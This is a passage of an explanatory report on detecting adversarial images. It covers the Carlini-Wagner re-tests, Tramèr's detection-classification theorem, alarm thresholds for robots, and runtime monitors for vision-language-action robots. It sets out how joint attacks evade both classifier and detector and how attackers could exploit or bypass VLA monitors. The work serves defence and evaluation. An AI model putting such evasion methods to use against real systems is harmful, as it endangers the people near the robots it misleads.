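step = 0.25 · [(1 − σ) · (+1 or −1 for the classifier) + σ · (+1 or −1 for the detector)]

With σ = 0.3, a pixel value moves by 0.25 of a brightness level if both gradients point the same way. If they conflict, it moves by 0.25 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.1 of a level in the direction that fools the classifier. The attack thus puts most of its change into pixels where fooling one network also helps fool the other.

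On CIFAR-10, the attack changed no pixel value by more than one brightness level out of 255. At σ = 0.3 and σ = 0.4, it reduced the detector's accuracy to close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing, and the classifier's accuracy to below 30%.

The researchers then trained a new detector against the same attack. They altered each training image with a probability of one half, choosing σ at random and always computing the attack against the detector's current weights. The new detector was more than 70% accurate for every σ. This is a real improvement, but the researchers trained and tested the detector on the same attack, so the result doesn't show how well it would detect others.

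### The 2017 re-tests

Carlini and Wagner re-tested ten detection methods at the three levels of attacker knowledge described earlier. They trained a copy of Metzen and colleagues' detector without the hardening, and confirmed that it caught 99% of images made with simple attacks such as the fast gradient sign method and JSMA. The best copy they could train caught 81% of images made with their own attack, which also targeted only the classifier, and flagged 28% of clean images.

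The two studies disagree less than the drop suggests. With equal numbers of clean and manipulated images, 81% and 28% correspond to an accuracy of 76.5%, and Metzen and colleagues had reported accuracies only a little above 80% for some strong attacks. The re-test mainly shows that a detector with such an accuracy is of little use in practice.

For the attacker with full knowledge, Carlini and Wagner treated the alarm as one more class and gave it a logit of its own:

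logit for "manipulated" = (detector's logit + 1) · (largest logit of the ordinary classes)

The detector's logit is positive when it classifies the image as manipulated. Suppose the classifier's largest logit is 4, for "cup". If the detector's logit is 0.5, the logit for "manipulated" is (1 + 0.5) × 4 = 6, which is the highest. If the detector's logit is −0.5, the logit for "manipulated" is (1 − 0.5) × 4 = 2, so "cup" has the highest logit. The attacker can run the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack on the classes including "manipulated", with "cup" as the target. If the attack succeeds, the image is wrongly classified as a cup and the detector does not flag it. Like the original attack, the formula uses logits instead of probabilities.

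This attack completely defeated the detector. The average L2 change it needed rose from 0.169 without the detector to 0.227 with it. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, this is a rise from about 0.8 to 1.0 brightness levels per value, and people still couldn't see the change.

To test an attacker with limited knowledge, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half and trained a detector on each half. The attacker had the classifier and one detector, and the defender used the other. Examples made against the first detector also fooled the second 84% of the time. High-confidence examples, which needed a 28% larger change to the image, fooled it 98% of the time. Both rates are for MNIST, which contains greyscale digits, so they are weaker evidence about colour photographs such as those in CIFAR-10, for which Metzen and colleagues had proposed the detector.

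### Layer statistics, density and randomness

Li and Li's cascade of PCA-based detectors failed even against an attacker who did not try to evade it. On CIFAR-10, its first stage caught 56% of the Carlini-Wagner images and flagged 40% of the clean ones, a slightly worse result than on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner report that the full cascade flagged 92% of clean images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

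Those last two figures are probably unfair to the design. Carlini and Wagner describe a cascade that rejects an image if any stage does. Li and Li's own rule, which rejects an image only if every stage does, would produce far fewer false alarms, but at the same settings it could catch at most 56% of the attacks on CIFAR-10.

Kernel density, which measures how close an image's activations are to those of training images with the same label, failed on CIFAR-10 for another reason. In 80% of cases, the adversarial example had a higher density than the original image.

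On MNIST the density measure did detect the standard attack, so Carlini and Wagner added a penalty to their objective:

penalty = max(−log(density) − m, 0)

Here m is the median of −log(density) over the training images. The penalty is zero once the altered digit has a higher density than half of the training images. The attacker first makes an ordinary adversarial example, then keeps altering it until the detector accepts it. This raised the average L2 change from 2.05 to 3.81, at which point people begin to notice it. The attacker doesn't need the defender's data, since an attacker with a separate 5% of the training set did equally well.

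Feinman and colleagues' second measure, the variation in the output when random units are switched off, resisted attack best. Carlini and Wagner first tried the extra-class method, and the detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. A tester who stopped there might have called the detector fairly robust, but the attack had done poorly because the measure is probabilistic, which disrupted the search. Carlini and Wagner then fixed several random choices of units and looked for an image that every resulting network would label as the target. If all the networks agree, the variation is small and the detector does not flag the image. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

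| Detector | Images | Result when the attacker ignores the detector | Average L2 change, without and with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network on one layer | CIFAR-10 | 81% caught, 28% false alarms | 0.169 and 0.227 |
| PCA on layers, first stage | CIFAR-10 | 56% caught, 40% false alarms | – |
| Kernel density | MNIST | attacks detected | 2.05 and 3.81 |
| Kernel density | CIFAR-10 | ineffective | – |
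| Random units off | MNIST | 75% caught | 2.05 and 3.68 |
| Random units off | CIFAR-10 | 95% caught | about 0.2 and 1.1 |

The fivefold increase in the last row is the strongest result for any of the ten methods, and Carlini and Wagner say that method is the only one they did not completely break. Even so, the altered CIFAR-10 pictures looked unchanged to people.

### What a robust detector would imply

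*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that anyone with a robust detector can use it to build a robust classifier for perturbations half as large, although the classifier would be far too slow to use. This limits how much easier detection can be than classification, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong, without working out the correct label.

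The proof needs a strict definition. A classifier with a detector is robust on an image at distance ε if it labels the clean image correctly without an alarm, and if it either labels correctly or rejects every altered version within ε. The slow classifier then works as follows:

1. Give the image to the original system. If there is no alarm, use its label.
2. If there is an alarm, search all images within ε/2 of this one for any that the system accepts, and use that image's label.

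An example with images as points on a ruler shows why the guarantee stops at half the distance. A clean picture of a cup is at 0, and ε = 8. Every image between −8 and 8 is either labelled "cup" or rejected. An attacker moves the picture to 4, where the detector rejects it. The slow classifier then searches within 4 of that point, from 0 to 8, for an accepted image. It will find at least one, because the range includes the clean picture, and any it finds will be labelled "cup", because the whole range lies within 8 of the clean picture. If the attacker could move the picture to 5, the search would run from 1 to 9. That range excludes the clean picture and could include a wrongly labelled image at 9.

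The search is infeasible in practice. For a CIFAR-10 image and a search distance of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values can take nine levels, which makes about 10²⁹³¹ possible images.

Tramèr also proved the converse. A defender with a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can build a detector for ε by rejecting every image within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. This is slow too, and it rejects clean images on which the classifier isn't robust.

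### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't rule out robust detectors or prove that any particular one is broken. It gives little reason to doubt a detector if unlimited computing time would make robust classification easy, since the slow robust classifier it implies would then be unsurprising. Tramèr makes a reasonable argument, separate from the proof, that this is unlikely because robust classification seems to be limited by data rather than computing power. Adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but does much worse on new ones. By this argument, a detector that worked as well as many papers suggest would amount to a breakthrough in classification, because the theorem's construction turns it into a robust classifier without additional training data.

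Methods with proofs of robustness provide some support. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier that Tramèr cites had a robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. A certified detector reached 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. Detection therefore let the defender withstand perturbations twice as large at similar robust accuracy, but hardly larger.

The theorem also requires a true distance, in which going directly from A to C is never longer than going through B. The usual measure of a patch, the number of connected pixels it covers, doesn't satisfy this condition. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to a sticker on a detergent bottle.

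### Using the theorem to judge a claim

A reader can turn a detector's published error rates into a minimum robust accuracy:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (missed attacks + false alarms + classifier's errors on clean images)

One detector that Tramèr examined missed 19% of attacks on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 4 and raised false alarms on 20% of clean images. The classifier it protected had an error rate of 5%. Subtracting these three rates from 100% gives the robust accuracy, at least 56%, that a classifier built from the detector would have at half the budget. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had a robust accuracy of 10% at that smaller budget, so either the detector was a huge but unreported advance in robust classification or its designers had tested it with too weak an attack.

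He made this comparison for 14 detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier well beyond the best of the time. Three from the previous section were among those he checked:

| Detector | Images and norm | Budget | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST, L2 | 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
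| Feinman and colleagues' measures | CIFAR-10, L2 | 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |

The comparison treats results against a fixed set of attacks as if they were claims about every possible attack. If a paper claims only that its detector catches attackers who don't know about it, Tramèr is not testing that paper's claim. The last column dates from 2021, so a reader today would need to look up the current best classifier. The calculation needs the missed attacks and false alarms at a single threshold, which an AUC doesn't give.

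### The defenders' case

A detector can be useful even if an expert can beat it. It may force the attacker to make larger changes to the image, as kernel density did on MNIST. It may also make it harder to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time, because the two goals conflict. Yun and colleagues measured this conflict for one part of their detector, a score based on reconstructing earlier layers from the last one. For 99.8% of 1,000 adversarial images, the change that best fooled the classifier pointed partly against the change that best lowered this score. The median cosine between the two directions was −0.76, where −1 means exactly opposite.

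Such a conflict slows an attack but does not necessarily stop it. On the same CIFAR-10 network, Yun and colleagues' full detector had an AUC of 99.99% when AutoAttack targeted only the classifier. They then attacked the classifier and detector together, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and the detector's threshold set to flag 5% of clean images. This attack failed on 21% to 23% of the images that the classifier had labelled correctly beforehand, depending on the relative weights given to fooling the classifier and evading the detector.

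The extra computing time is not much of an obstacle either. In *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (2025), a master's thesis at Leiden University, Rojas needed about 100 seconds on one graphics card to attack a single image with 12 weightings. Rojas considers a longer search impractical, but someone preparing one sticker for one robot could let it run overnight. The attacker also may not need an expert, since AI agents broke some of the published defences in the benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) without human help.

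Secrecy is a better argument because, as Metzen and colleagues point out, users often see a classifier's output, while the detector's output usually stays inside the system. Yun and colleagues tested such an attacker, who could query the classifier 1,000 times per image but did not account for the detector. The system withstood the attack on 5.5% of images without the detector and on 97.6% with it.

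That protection lasts only as long as the attacker doesn't suspect a detector. The transfer results show that an attacker who knows the type of detector can train a substitute. Little about the system is secret if its owner installs a published detector on a standard network. A robot also reveals that it has a detector if it visibly stops at every alarm.

All these tests altered stored images. An attacker who must print a sticker that fools both the classifier and the detector from many angles has a harder task and would probably need a more visible pattern. This may be the best reason to expect a detector to help a robot, but none of these studies tested it.

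### Detectors trained on adaptive attacks

Defenders can also follow Metzen and colleagues and train the detector on attacks that try to evade it. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, provide the most informative recent test. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of it. Training uses images that give the classifier a wrong label and also mislead the verifier, and the verifier learns to recover the correct label. In use, the suspicion score is

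1 − (verifier's probability for the classifier's label)

If the classifier labels an image "cup" and the verifier gives "cup" a probability of 0.03, the score is 0.97 and the system will probably reject the image. The verifier takes the image itself as input, so it isn't a layer-activation detector. The system uses activations only during training, when "signatures" (typical activation patterns for each class) help to generate images whose activations resemble those of the target class.

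The researchers attacked each detector directly, with its threshold set to flag about 5% of clean images. The table shows the share of images that both fooled the classifier and got past the detector. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 of objects similar to those in CIFAR-10. The L-infinity budget was 8/255 and the L2 budget was 3.

| Detector and attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
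|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier on activations, L-infinity | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance, simplified, L-infinity | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Verifier, L-infinity | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Verifier, L2 | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

The two detectors not trained on adaptive attacks were practically useless. The verifier stopped a little under half of the L-infinity attacks, and two attack procedures it was not trained on succeeded no more often than the one used in its training.

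The budgets differ in size as well as in norm, so the L2 results may not come only from a failure to generalise to another norm. On a CIFAR-10 picture, a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 has an L2 norm of only 1.7, so the L2 attacker could make much larger changes. On a full-size STL-10 picture (96 × 96 pixels), the same perturbation has a norm of 5.2. If the researchers used pictures of that size, the L2 budget was the smaller of the two on STL-10, which may explain why the verifier did best on that dataset.

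The improvement came from adaptive training. Without it, 99.8% of the attacks on CIFAR-10 got past the verifier in a single run, compared with 53.8% when it was used. The signatures in the paper's title made detection slightly worse. Leaving them out lowered the average share of attacks that got past the verifier from 57.2% to 51.1%, but also made the verifier less accurate on clean images.

Tramèr's formula gives no reason to doubt these results. On CIFAR-10, 57% missed attacks, 6% false alarms and 7% classifier errors imply a robust accuracy of at least 30%, far below the 79% he gives for the best classifier at half the budget. But 30% is low enough that the verifier may be no better than an adversarially trained classifier, which keeps roughly 46% accuracy at the full budget without a second network. The verifier does let the robot keep its original classifier, which is 93% accurate on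 clean images.

Yun and colleagues combined the two approaches by putting their detector on an adversarially trained classifier. The joint attack failed on over 93% of images. If that classifier labels 86% of clean images correctly, as the one in Shafahi and colleagues' study did, the system's robust accuracy would be at least about 75%. This is high but below Tramèr's 79%. But the attack may have been too weak. It worked best with the largest of the three weights tried for evading the detector, so an even larger weight might have worked better. Yun and colleagues call for stronger attacks.

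### Adaptive tests that may be too weak

The same problem arises with *GraphRectify*, the detector that Vashagh and Razavi-Far moved from one classifier to another. When they attacked the classifier and detector together, they always gave equal weight to fooling each one, but Metzen and colleagues' detector failed only at certain weights.

The one-step attack also evaded the detector better than the 100-step attack. The detector's AUC was 83.6% against one step and 91.2% against 100. More steps should help an attacker, so this result resembles a warning sign of gradient masking. A simpler possibility is that the 100-step attack uses its later steps on a classifier it has already fooled, because its loss keeps rising as the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer grows. In either case, the average AUC of 87.7% probably overstates how well the detector would do against a better attack.

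Rojas varied the weight from 0 to 10 and reported the attacker's best result. The thesis proposes a detector that trains several small networks to imitate a larger one on clean images, and treats disagreement between them as a sign of an attack. With thresholds set to flag 10% of clean images, the joint attack almost always succeeded against every detector on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including Mahalanobis distance. On SVHN it succeeded only about 20% of the time against the new detector, but nearly always against the others. The SVHN result is promising, though each attack had only 20 steps and no restarts.

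### The dispute over layer ensembles

A related defence uses the layers to correct the label instead of raising an alarm. In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Fort and Lakshminarayanan attached a classifier to each of several layers, gave the network noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, and combined the predictions so that no single layer could determine the result. They argued that when an attack changes the final label, classifiers on many earlier layers still predict the right one. Detectors that look for inconsistency between layers rely on the same idea. The system did well against AutoAttack, and attacks on it produced changes that looked to people like the target class, which suggested that its gradients were meaningful.

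Later that year, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr replied in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that the randomness and the voting had hidden the useful gradients. They removed most of the reported robustness with standard adaptive techniques. The observation about earlier layers still holds for attacks aimed only at the final label, but an attacker who knows that those layers also vote will include them in the objective. An attacker can likewise include an inconsistency detector in the objective, as Yun and colleagues showed with their own joint attack.

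### A checklist for judging a detector paper

Carlini and Wagner's recommendations still cover much of what a reader should look for, and later work adds several checks:

1. Look for an attack designed for this particular detector. Without one, the results apply only to attackers who ignore it.
2. Check that the paper counts images that fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time.
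3. See whether the attack tried several weightings of the two goals. If the best one lies at the end of the range, the range was too short.
4. Look for the warning signs of gradient masking, such as an attack that does worse with more steps.
5. Find the detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate. Carlini and Wagner suggest a false-alarm rate of 1%.
6. Add up the missed attacks, false alarms and classifier errors, subtract the sum from 1, and compare the result with the best current classifier at half the budget. A much higher figure calls for a stronger attack before anyone relies on the detector.
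7. Check which norms and budgets the test covered, and whether it included stickers.
8. Look for results on something harder than MNIST, preferably with images from the robot's own camera.
9. Compare the system with an adversarially trained classifier under the same attack. If the detector adds little, the simpler system is preferable.
10. Check that the code is public. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of their ten detectors, which leaves room for argument about whether they attacked the right thing.

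## Setting the threshold and the robot's response to an alarm

A detector gives every image a suspicion score, and whoever installs it has to choose the threshold at which it raises an alarm. They usually base this on the scores the detector gives to clean images. With 10,000 clean images and a target of 1% false alarms, they set the threshold just below the hundredth-highest score. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms.

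Carlini and Wagner suggest a false-alarm rate of 1%, which is a good standard for comparing detectors but far too high for a robot that checks every picture its camera takes.

### What 1% means at camera speed

A camera running at 30 frames a second takes 108,000 pictures an hour. A detector that flags 1% of clean pictures would therefore raise 1,080 false alarms an hour, or one every 3.3 seconds on average. If the robot paused for two seconds after each one, it would stand still for more than a third of the time.

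Real attacks are also rare, so most alarms are false. If p is the share of frames that an attacker has manipulated, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are right = p · d / (p · d + (1 − p) · f)

Suppose a doctored bottle is in view for ten seconds in every 28 hours of operation. About one frame in 10,000 is then manipulated, and a million frames give these results:

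| Detection rate, false-alarm rate | Manipulated frames flagged | Clean frames flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99%, 1% | 99 of 100 | 9,999 of 999,900 | about 1% |
| 81%, 28% | 81 of 100 | 279,972 of 999,900 | about 0.03% |
| 99%, 0.01% | 99 of 100 | 100 of 999,900 | about 50% |

The rates in the middle row come from Carlini and Wagner's re-test of Metzen and colleagues' detector. The false-alarm rate matters most here. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would change almost nothing, but cutting the false-alarm rate to one in 10,000, as in the last row, makes half the alarms correct. The robot would still raise about 11 false alarms an hour.

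An alarm that is right 1% of the time can still be useful if preventing one attack outweighs the trouble of responding a hundred times. It easily does if the robot only takes a second look at the bottle, but it may not if the robot calls the owner to the kitchen.

A robot with a separate classifier can also check fewer pictures. If it picks up 60 objects an hour and checks one picture before each pickup, a false alarm rate of 1% means 0.6 false alarms an hour. A vision-language-action model (VLA) can't cut its checks as much, because it keeps turning new images into movements throughout the task.

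Very low false-alarm rates are hard to verify. One false alarm per eight-hour day is one in 864,000 frames. By a standard statistical rule, 95% confidence in that rate requires about three times as many independent clean frames without an alarm, or 24 hours of video. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a tester needs many more hours of video, recorded in different rooms and lighting.

### Waiting for several alarms in a row

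To reduce its responses to false alarms, the robot could wait for three alarms in a row before responding. If frames were independent, a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame would produce three in a row about once in a million frames, or about once every nine hours at 30 frames per second.

But frames a thirtieth of a second apart show nearly the same scene, so whatever caused one false alarm will probably cause the next. Suppose reflections on bottles cause all the false alarms and each reflection lasts one second. The 1,080 false alarms then come in 36 runs of 30, and the rule lets all 36 runs through.

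In *PATCH*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured how much false alarms depend on the scene. They recorded two robot arms, one folding a towel and the other putting a cup in a rack, and tested several monitors on 400 short stretches of these recordings. A monitor should raise an alarm only if something blocks the arm's path and stays there. The table shows how often each monitor raised an alarm. The monitor in each of the last three rows adds something to the one in the row above.

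| Monitor | Clean scene | Lasting clutter outside the path | Brief obstruction | Lasting obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from familiar images | 1% | 78% | 90% | 99% |
| Unexpected change in parts of the image | 9% | 12% | 97% | 98% |
| + only along the arm's path | 5% | 4% | 91% | 97% |
| + prediction of how the scene should change | 5% | 5% | 31% | 94% |
| + waiting, and ignoring the arm's own movement | 5% | 4% | 7% | 97% |

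The first monitor's threshold looked excellent on clean scenes, but with an object left on the table, the monitor raised false alarms 78% of the time. In the full system, the last step greatly reduced false alarms from brief obstructions. It made almost no difference with lasting clutter, because the restriction to the arm's path had already dealt with that.

An attacker could exploit this restriction. Zhou and colleagues tested ordinary disturbances, not adversarial ones. A printed patch can mislead a VLA without covering the object the robot is handling, and the monitor would probably treat such a patch as harmless clutter if it lay beside the arm's path.

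Waiting for several alarms before responding also helps an attacker who can evade the detector some of the time. If the rule requires three alarms in a row, the attacker can prevent a response by evading the detector on one frame in every three. A rule that requires alarms on seven of the last ten frames is harder to defeat, but takes longer to trigger.

### Responding to an alarm

**Stopping** is safe if a motionless robot can do no harm, as with an arm above an empty table, but it can be dangerous if the robot is pouring boiling water or balancing on two legs. Cutting the power may also make the gripper drop what it is holding, so the robot usually has to stand still with its grip closed. Zhou and colleagues' robots do this first. To clear the problem, they then try a recovery movement of their own, followed by help from another robot and finally from a person.

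A robot that stops after an alarm must also detect when it can start again. In 20 live tests with a blocked path, a monitor modelled on an earlier method, FIPER, raised the alarm correctly 16 times but detected that the path was clear again only 7 times, and the robot finished 6 of the 20 tasks. Zhou and colleagues' own monitor raised the alarm correctly 18 times and detected the cleared path 18 times, and the robot finished 17 tasks.

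An attacker who only wants to disable the robot can exploit this response by leaving a suspicious pattern in view. This is easier than making the robot pick up the wrong object, because the pattern only has to look abnormal. Some attacks can freeze even a robot that has no detector. The Robot Report's *The Missing Layer in Robot Safety Assurance* (2026), an article sponsored by the security company VicOne, describes one called FreezeVLA, in which a single image makes the robot ignore later instructions.

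**Slowing down** is useful when the main danger is a collision. At half the speed, an arm has a quarter of the kinetic energy, and the detector processes twice as many frames per centimetre of movement. The task takes longer, and a wrong label stays wrong, so the robot still puts the detergent in the cupboard. An attacker could also keep the robot slow all day by causing repeated false alarms, which its owner might mistake for an ordinary fault.

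Asking a person, as the iCub does when it rejects an image, works well against perturbations too small to see, because the person still recognises the object. It is safe only if the robot can wait. It also takes up the person's attention, and if 99 requests in 100 are false alarms, people will probably start approving them without looking. An attacker could encourage this by causing false alarms for a few days before the real attack. Asking "What is this?" is therefore safer than asking for permission to continue, because the person has to look at the object to answer.

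**Checking another view or sensor** is often the best first response, because it disrupts the robot's work so little that it is practical even when most alarms are false. Moving the camera defeats many perturbations computed for a single view, but it is much less useful against objects like the 3D-printed turtle, which fooled a classifier from most angles. A scale or a barcode reader provides more independent evidence, but adds hardware and takes time. The check is safe only if the second source is at least as hard to fool as the camera. If the robot trusts the barcode whenever the detector raises an alarm, an attacker can stick a false barcode on the bottle and trigger an alarm on purpose.

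These responses work best together. The household robot could hold still and look again from another angle, then ask its owner only if the classifier labels the two views differently or the detector still raises an alarm.

### Monitors for vision-language-action models

In 2026, researchers published several runtime monitors for VLAs. Most of the tests concerned ordinary failures, such as a dropped object, so they provide little evidence about attacks.

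In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) tested monitors against attacks in simulation. One of their models, DeepThinkVLA, writes a short plan before it moves. Their "plan-action consistency" check compares the object, direction and grip in this plan with the instruction. If the instruction mentions a cup and the plan mentions detergent, the check's score drops.

The check caught every attack that only swapped the object's name in the plan, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. When the attacker also put the correct name back into the altered plan, the check caught 1.7% of attacks, fewer than random flagging would.

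The check also did poorly when the attacker changed the camera image. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, it caught 19% to 38% of fast gradient sign attacks, depending on the size of the perturbation. Random flagging would have caught 10%. The attacker didn't have to know about the check, because the plan and the movement both depend on the altered image, so they tend to change together and remain consistent.

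The researchers then added a second signal, the Mahalanobis distance between the robot's movements and those in clean runs. They attacked DeepThinkVLA with ten-step PGD and a budget of 8/255, which lowered its success rate from 93.0% to 49.8%. When both signals were weighted equally, the monitor flagged 27.7% of the attacked runs and 8.5% of the clean ones.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the monitor doesn't help, because only 42.2% of the attacked runs succeeded without an alarm. On clean runs, it lowered task success by about 8 percentage points. But they count every flagged run as a failure, so no monitor could help by this measure. The monitor flagged 27.7% of the attacked runs, and their figures imply that about 20 of those 27.7 percentage points were runs that would have failed anyway, which is 40% of all the failures. Stopping those runs could be valuable if the alarms came before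 any harm. An attacker lowered the detection rate further by also keeping the movements close to normal.

The study also shows that a badly chosen threshold can make a comparison between monitors misleading. With an uncalibrated threshold, the text check alone flagged 40% to 67% of clean runs, and the combined monitor seemed to outperform it by 24.6 percentage points. That advantage disappeared when the researchers aimed for the same false-alarm rate with both.

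*Progress Probes* takes a different approach, closer to a layer-activation detector. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, trained a linear model to read a VLA's activations and estimate what share of the task remains. The suspicion score is

estimated share remaining − share that normally remains at this time

If a task usually takes 100 steps, 40% of it should remain at step 60. If the model estimates from the activations that 70% remains, the score is the difference, 0.3, and the robot is probably stuck. Training the model requires only successful runs.

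With a false-alarm rate of 5%, this monitor caught 64% of failures in simulation, but none in the first quarter of a run and only 19% by the halfway point. On average, an alarm came 60% of the way through. That may leave enough time to save a stalled task, but may be too late to stop an arm that is about to hit someone.

Bhardwaj and colleagues did not test attacks. If an attack made the robot carry the detergent smoothly to the cupboard, the task might appear to progress normally, and the monitor might not raise an alarm. An attacker with access to the VLA could also include the linear model in the attack's objective, as in the joint attacks on image detectors.

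### Delay and computing load

A camera that takes 30 frames a second leaves the monitor 33 milliseconds to process each frame. A monitor that takes longer either skips frames or falls behind. The table shows measured delays and how far an arm moving at half a metre per second would travel during each one.

| Monitor | Delay per check | Movement of the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Trinh and colleagues' combined monitor | about 0.01 ms | 0.005 mm |
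| Bhardwaj and colleagues' linear model | 0.026 ms | 0.013 mm |
| FIPER-style monitor | 3.94 ms | 2 mm |
| Zhou and colleagues' monitor | 18.1 ms | 9 mm |
| Robometer, a vision-language model with 4 billion weights | 550 ms | 28 cm |
| Vision-language model on a remote computer | 2,850 ms | 1.4 m |

The researchers measured these times on different hardware, so small differences mean little. Bhardwaj and colleagues' model is so fast because it uses activations the VLA has already computed, as simple layer-activation detectors also do. Zhou and colleagues measured 18.1 milliseconds on a powerful desktop graphics card, and a robot's onboard computer could easily take longer than 33 milliseconds. The remote model often recognised a blocked path, but its answer could arrive after the arm had hit something.

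A designer also has to decide whether the robot waits for the detector's result before acting. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) describes both options for small classifiers on microcontrollers, the simple chips found in many appliances. Its detector measures the chip's power consumption while the last layer runs and compares it with the usual pattern for the predicted class. In one mode, the chip withholds the label until the check is complete. Classification and the check together take about 2.6 milliseconds, of which the check adds 1.6. In the other, the device acts on the label at once and another chip raises the alarm afterwards, so the device may briefly act on a wrong label. Paul and Zuzak estimate that the alarm would take 13 to 871 milliseconds, depending on the connection between the chips.

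An extra 1.6 milliseconds is negligible for a robot arm, so waiting for the result is better. If the monitor takes half a second, the robot could wait only before irreversible steps, such as closing the gripper or pouring, and otherwise keep moving.

The detector made 40 errors on 318,400 inputs, all of them missed attacks. However, the adaptive attacker in the study only reduced the perturbation until the alarm stopped, and did not search for an image with a normal power pattern. Paul and Zuzak warn that ageing hardware can cause false alarms, so the owner has to recalibrate the detector from time to time. A detector that reads activations probably needs recalibrating too, since a scratched lens or a new kitchen lamp changes clean images.

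### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to protect them against attacks. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes (adversarial examples or model evasion). The article doesn't set a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

Article 15 will not apply directly to most robots that count as machinery. According to the law firm Cooley, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 exempts machinery from most of the AI Act's high-risk rules. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, by 2 August 2028 according to EUROGIP (2026), a French workplace-safety organisation. For other systems, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated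 products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard. Its section on "protection against corruption", as the consultancy IBF Solutions describes it, requires that connecting another device to a machine not create a hazard. That section is less relevant to an attack that uses a sticker on a bottle, because the sticker is not connected to the machine. The regulation does not mention adversarial examples. EUROGIP notes that there are no harmonised machinery standards for AI yet, although the safety requirements apply in full.

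The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A classifier that sorts cups and detergent for convenience would probably not qualify, but a detector that stops the robot to prevent injuries might. Ståhl and Romani (2026) object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that the changes leave workers without guaranteed safeguards until the new machinery rules arrive. They give the example of a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise a person and keeps no record of why.
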